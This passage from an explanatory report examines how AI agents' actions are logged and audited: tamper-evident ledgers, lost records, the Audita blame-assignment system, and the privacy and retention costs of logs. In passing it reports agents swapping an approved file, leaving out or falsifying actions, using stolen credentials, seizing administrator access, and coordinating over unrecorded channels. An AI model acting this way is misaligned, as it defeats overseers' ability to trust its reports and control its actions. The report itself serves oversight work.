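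The system adds records of the decision, execution, receipt and completion to a shared ledger that the agent cannot edit. An approval includes a hash of the exact file to run and works only once. Jing added both rules after finding faults in an earlier version, including one that let an agent obtain approval for one file and then replace it with another. Two of seven such attempts deleted a test file, but none succeeded after the repair.

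When Jing's benchmark submitted actions one at a time, the ledger contained all four records for every action. But when several programs wrote to it at once, it lost records without any error message. The loss was 9.7 percent with two writers, 21.9 percent with four and 31.3 percent with eight. Twelve lines were damaged, and the program that read the ledger skipped them without reporting them.

Log entries can be lost without an attacker, because programs that write to one file at the same moment can overwrite or split each other's lines. Jing prevented this by letting only one program write at a time and making it wait until the record was safely on disk. Losses fell to zero across five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

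The ledger also took longer to search as it grew, which delayed the executor because it had to find the approval before acting. At 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the file cut this to less than one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing warns that an attacker could slow the system by repeatedly requesting very old approvals. At four records per action, the 17,613 actions recovered after the Hugging Face attack would fill more than 70,000 lines.

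These tests ran on one Windows computer, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. They show that a log can be complete in a demonstration but lose nearly a third of its records in ordinary use. The Agent Flight Recorder passes all its entries through a single writer, which should avoid this fault, but its published tests do not measure lost entries.

### Audita and the question of blame

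In Du and Chen's system, Audita, the agents write much of the record themselves. Each message between agents contains its author, its content, references to the earlier messages it responds to, its intended effect, and the author's digital signature. A separate recorder adds delivery receipts and seals the messages in a Merkle tree. If agent B receives an instruction from agent A and cites it when ordering a payment, B has stated in a signed message that it acted because of A.

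Audita then calculates how much responsibility each agent bears for a harmful outcome. It looks for X, a smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, while holding another set, W, as it was. Each author in X receives the grade:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

The vertical bars mean the number of messages in a set. Suppose two agents each order the payment of a false invoice, and either order alone would be enough. Removing one order doesn't stop the payment, so X has to contain both. W is empty, and each agent gets a grade of one half. A method that looks for a single culprit would have to pick one agent arbitrarily or find neither responsible. Audita reruns the incident without the messages in X to check the result. It separately checks whether each agent broke a rule, because an agent can contribute to harm while doing what it should.

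In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for an AI model that read the log and named a culprit. Audita's error was zero on simulated robot accidents, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy because the researchers calculated the correct answers from the same theory of causation that Audita uses. On 184 logs of incidents that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41 percent of the time, no better than the 41 to 51 percent achieved by AI models that read the logs.

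The signatures helped when someone tampered with the record. Forged messages in an unsigned copy led to an innocent agent being blamed in all 450 tests, but did not change Audita's verdict on the signed record. When the researchers deleted messages, Audita reported a wider range of possible responsibility and flagged the gaps. When they moved 31 percent of the agents' coordination to an unrecorded channel, Audita missed about 16 percent of the responsibility but did not shift it to anyone else.

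Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a signing key, which is a strong assumption for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face with stolen credentials. An agent with a stolen key could sign messages as another agent, and the messages would pass every check. Exact reruns also require a model with reproducible answers, which most commercial services do not offer.

### Who should write the entry

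An agent can record why it acted, what it had read and which alternatives it rejected. It can also leave actions out or describe them falsely, as some agents did during the July attack. A signature does not prevent this, because an agent can sign a false statement.

The service that carries out an action keeps a better record of it than the agent does. A payment service records the amount, the account and the time, and its operator has no reason to disguise what the agent did. But the service's log does not show why the agent requested the payment, and it covers only the requests the service receives.

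An investigator who has both the agent's record and the services' records can compare them to find actions the agent did not report, as well as actions it claimed but may not have carried out. If the agent lists 40 payments and the payment service lists 41, the investigator can start with the extra one. A program can make this comparison every few minutes if both records use the same request number for each action. Regulators use a similar check in the Consolidated Audit Trail, where the sender and the receiver both report each order.

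Comparing the two records does not work if the agent can alter both. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to the machines that ran Artifactory, so that service could no longer provide an independent record. A recorder outside the agents' containers could have supplied the missing timestamps and survived the containers' resets, but it would not have shown what agents did on computers they had taken over elsewhere.

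### The case against keeping everything

A complete log of an e-mail assistant contains copies of the e-mail it handles, including messages from people who never agreed to use the assistant. Passwords and access keys also end up in the log, with the commands that used them. Someone who steals the log may get more from it than from any single system the agent could reach.

Agent logs also record what employees do. For example, a log might show that employee 31 approved an invoice payment at 09:13:40, three seconds after the request arrived. An auditor could infer that the employee probably did not read the invoice. A manager could use the same times to rank staff by speed, which would encourage them to approve requests even faster. Article 12 of the EU AI Act creates a similar record of employees by requiring the logs of biometric systems to identify the people who check matches.

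Text logs need much less storage than screenshots. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 text entries take up about 51 megabytes. A browser agent that saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot at every step would use 50 gigabytes over the same number of steps. At 100,000 steps a day, six months of screenshots would fill about nine terabytes. Protecting and searching a log usually costs more than the disks it is stored on.

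A company also cannot promise that only it will read its logs. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but a second judge upheld it in June.

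OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold those it had already preserved. The order to keep conversations did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store their conversations. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Users who had deleted a conversation in the summer of 2025 could not know whether lawyers would examine it.

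### Keeping less

The simplest protection is to delete logs after a short time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar arrangement for agents, with longer periods for risky work such as financial decisions and purchases. They accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible if a customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, and suggest limiting such agreements to approved customers. If nobody notices a problem within a short retention period, the logs needed to investigate it will be deleted.

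Redaction removes names, passwords and other sensitive details before anyone shares a log. Ezell and colleagues propose putting the redacted version in an incident report and giving investigators the full one on request. A program can remove passwords from the stored log too, since investigators rarely need them. Removing other text is riskier. In a case like EchoLeak, a program that deletes private e-mails would also delete the attacker's instructions, which investigators need as evidence.

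A company can also keep only hashes in the main log. The Agent Flight Recorder does this and stores the full content separately, encrypting each entry with a different key. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the rest. This protects privacy only while the company and the auditor keep to that arrangement. If a court demands the key for the whole epoch, whoever holds it can calculate the key for every entry in that epoch.

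Hashes of short or predictable data are easy to reverse by guessing. If a log contains the hash of a four-digit code, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

Encryption also lets a company delete content without breaking the hash chain. The company destroys the key, which leaves the hash in the log but makes the content unreadable. In the Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one entry's key is not enough, because the company can regenerate it from the epoch's key, and can regenerate the epoch's key from its master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this form of deletion satisfies European data protection law, partly because the remaining details, such as times and tool names, may still identify someone.

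A company using the invoice agent could combine these methods by deleting the reasoning after 30 days and the documents after six months, but keeping the amounts, approvals and hashes for several years. If the supplier complained in the eighth month, an investigator could still see who approved the payment and which account received it. The company's copy of the false invoice would be gone, but if the supplier or the bank had kept a copy, the investigator could check it against the hash.
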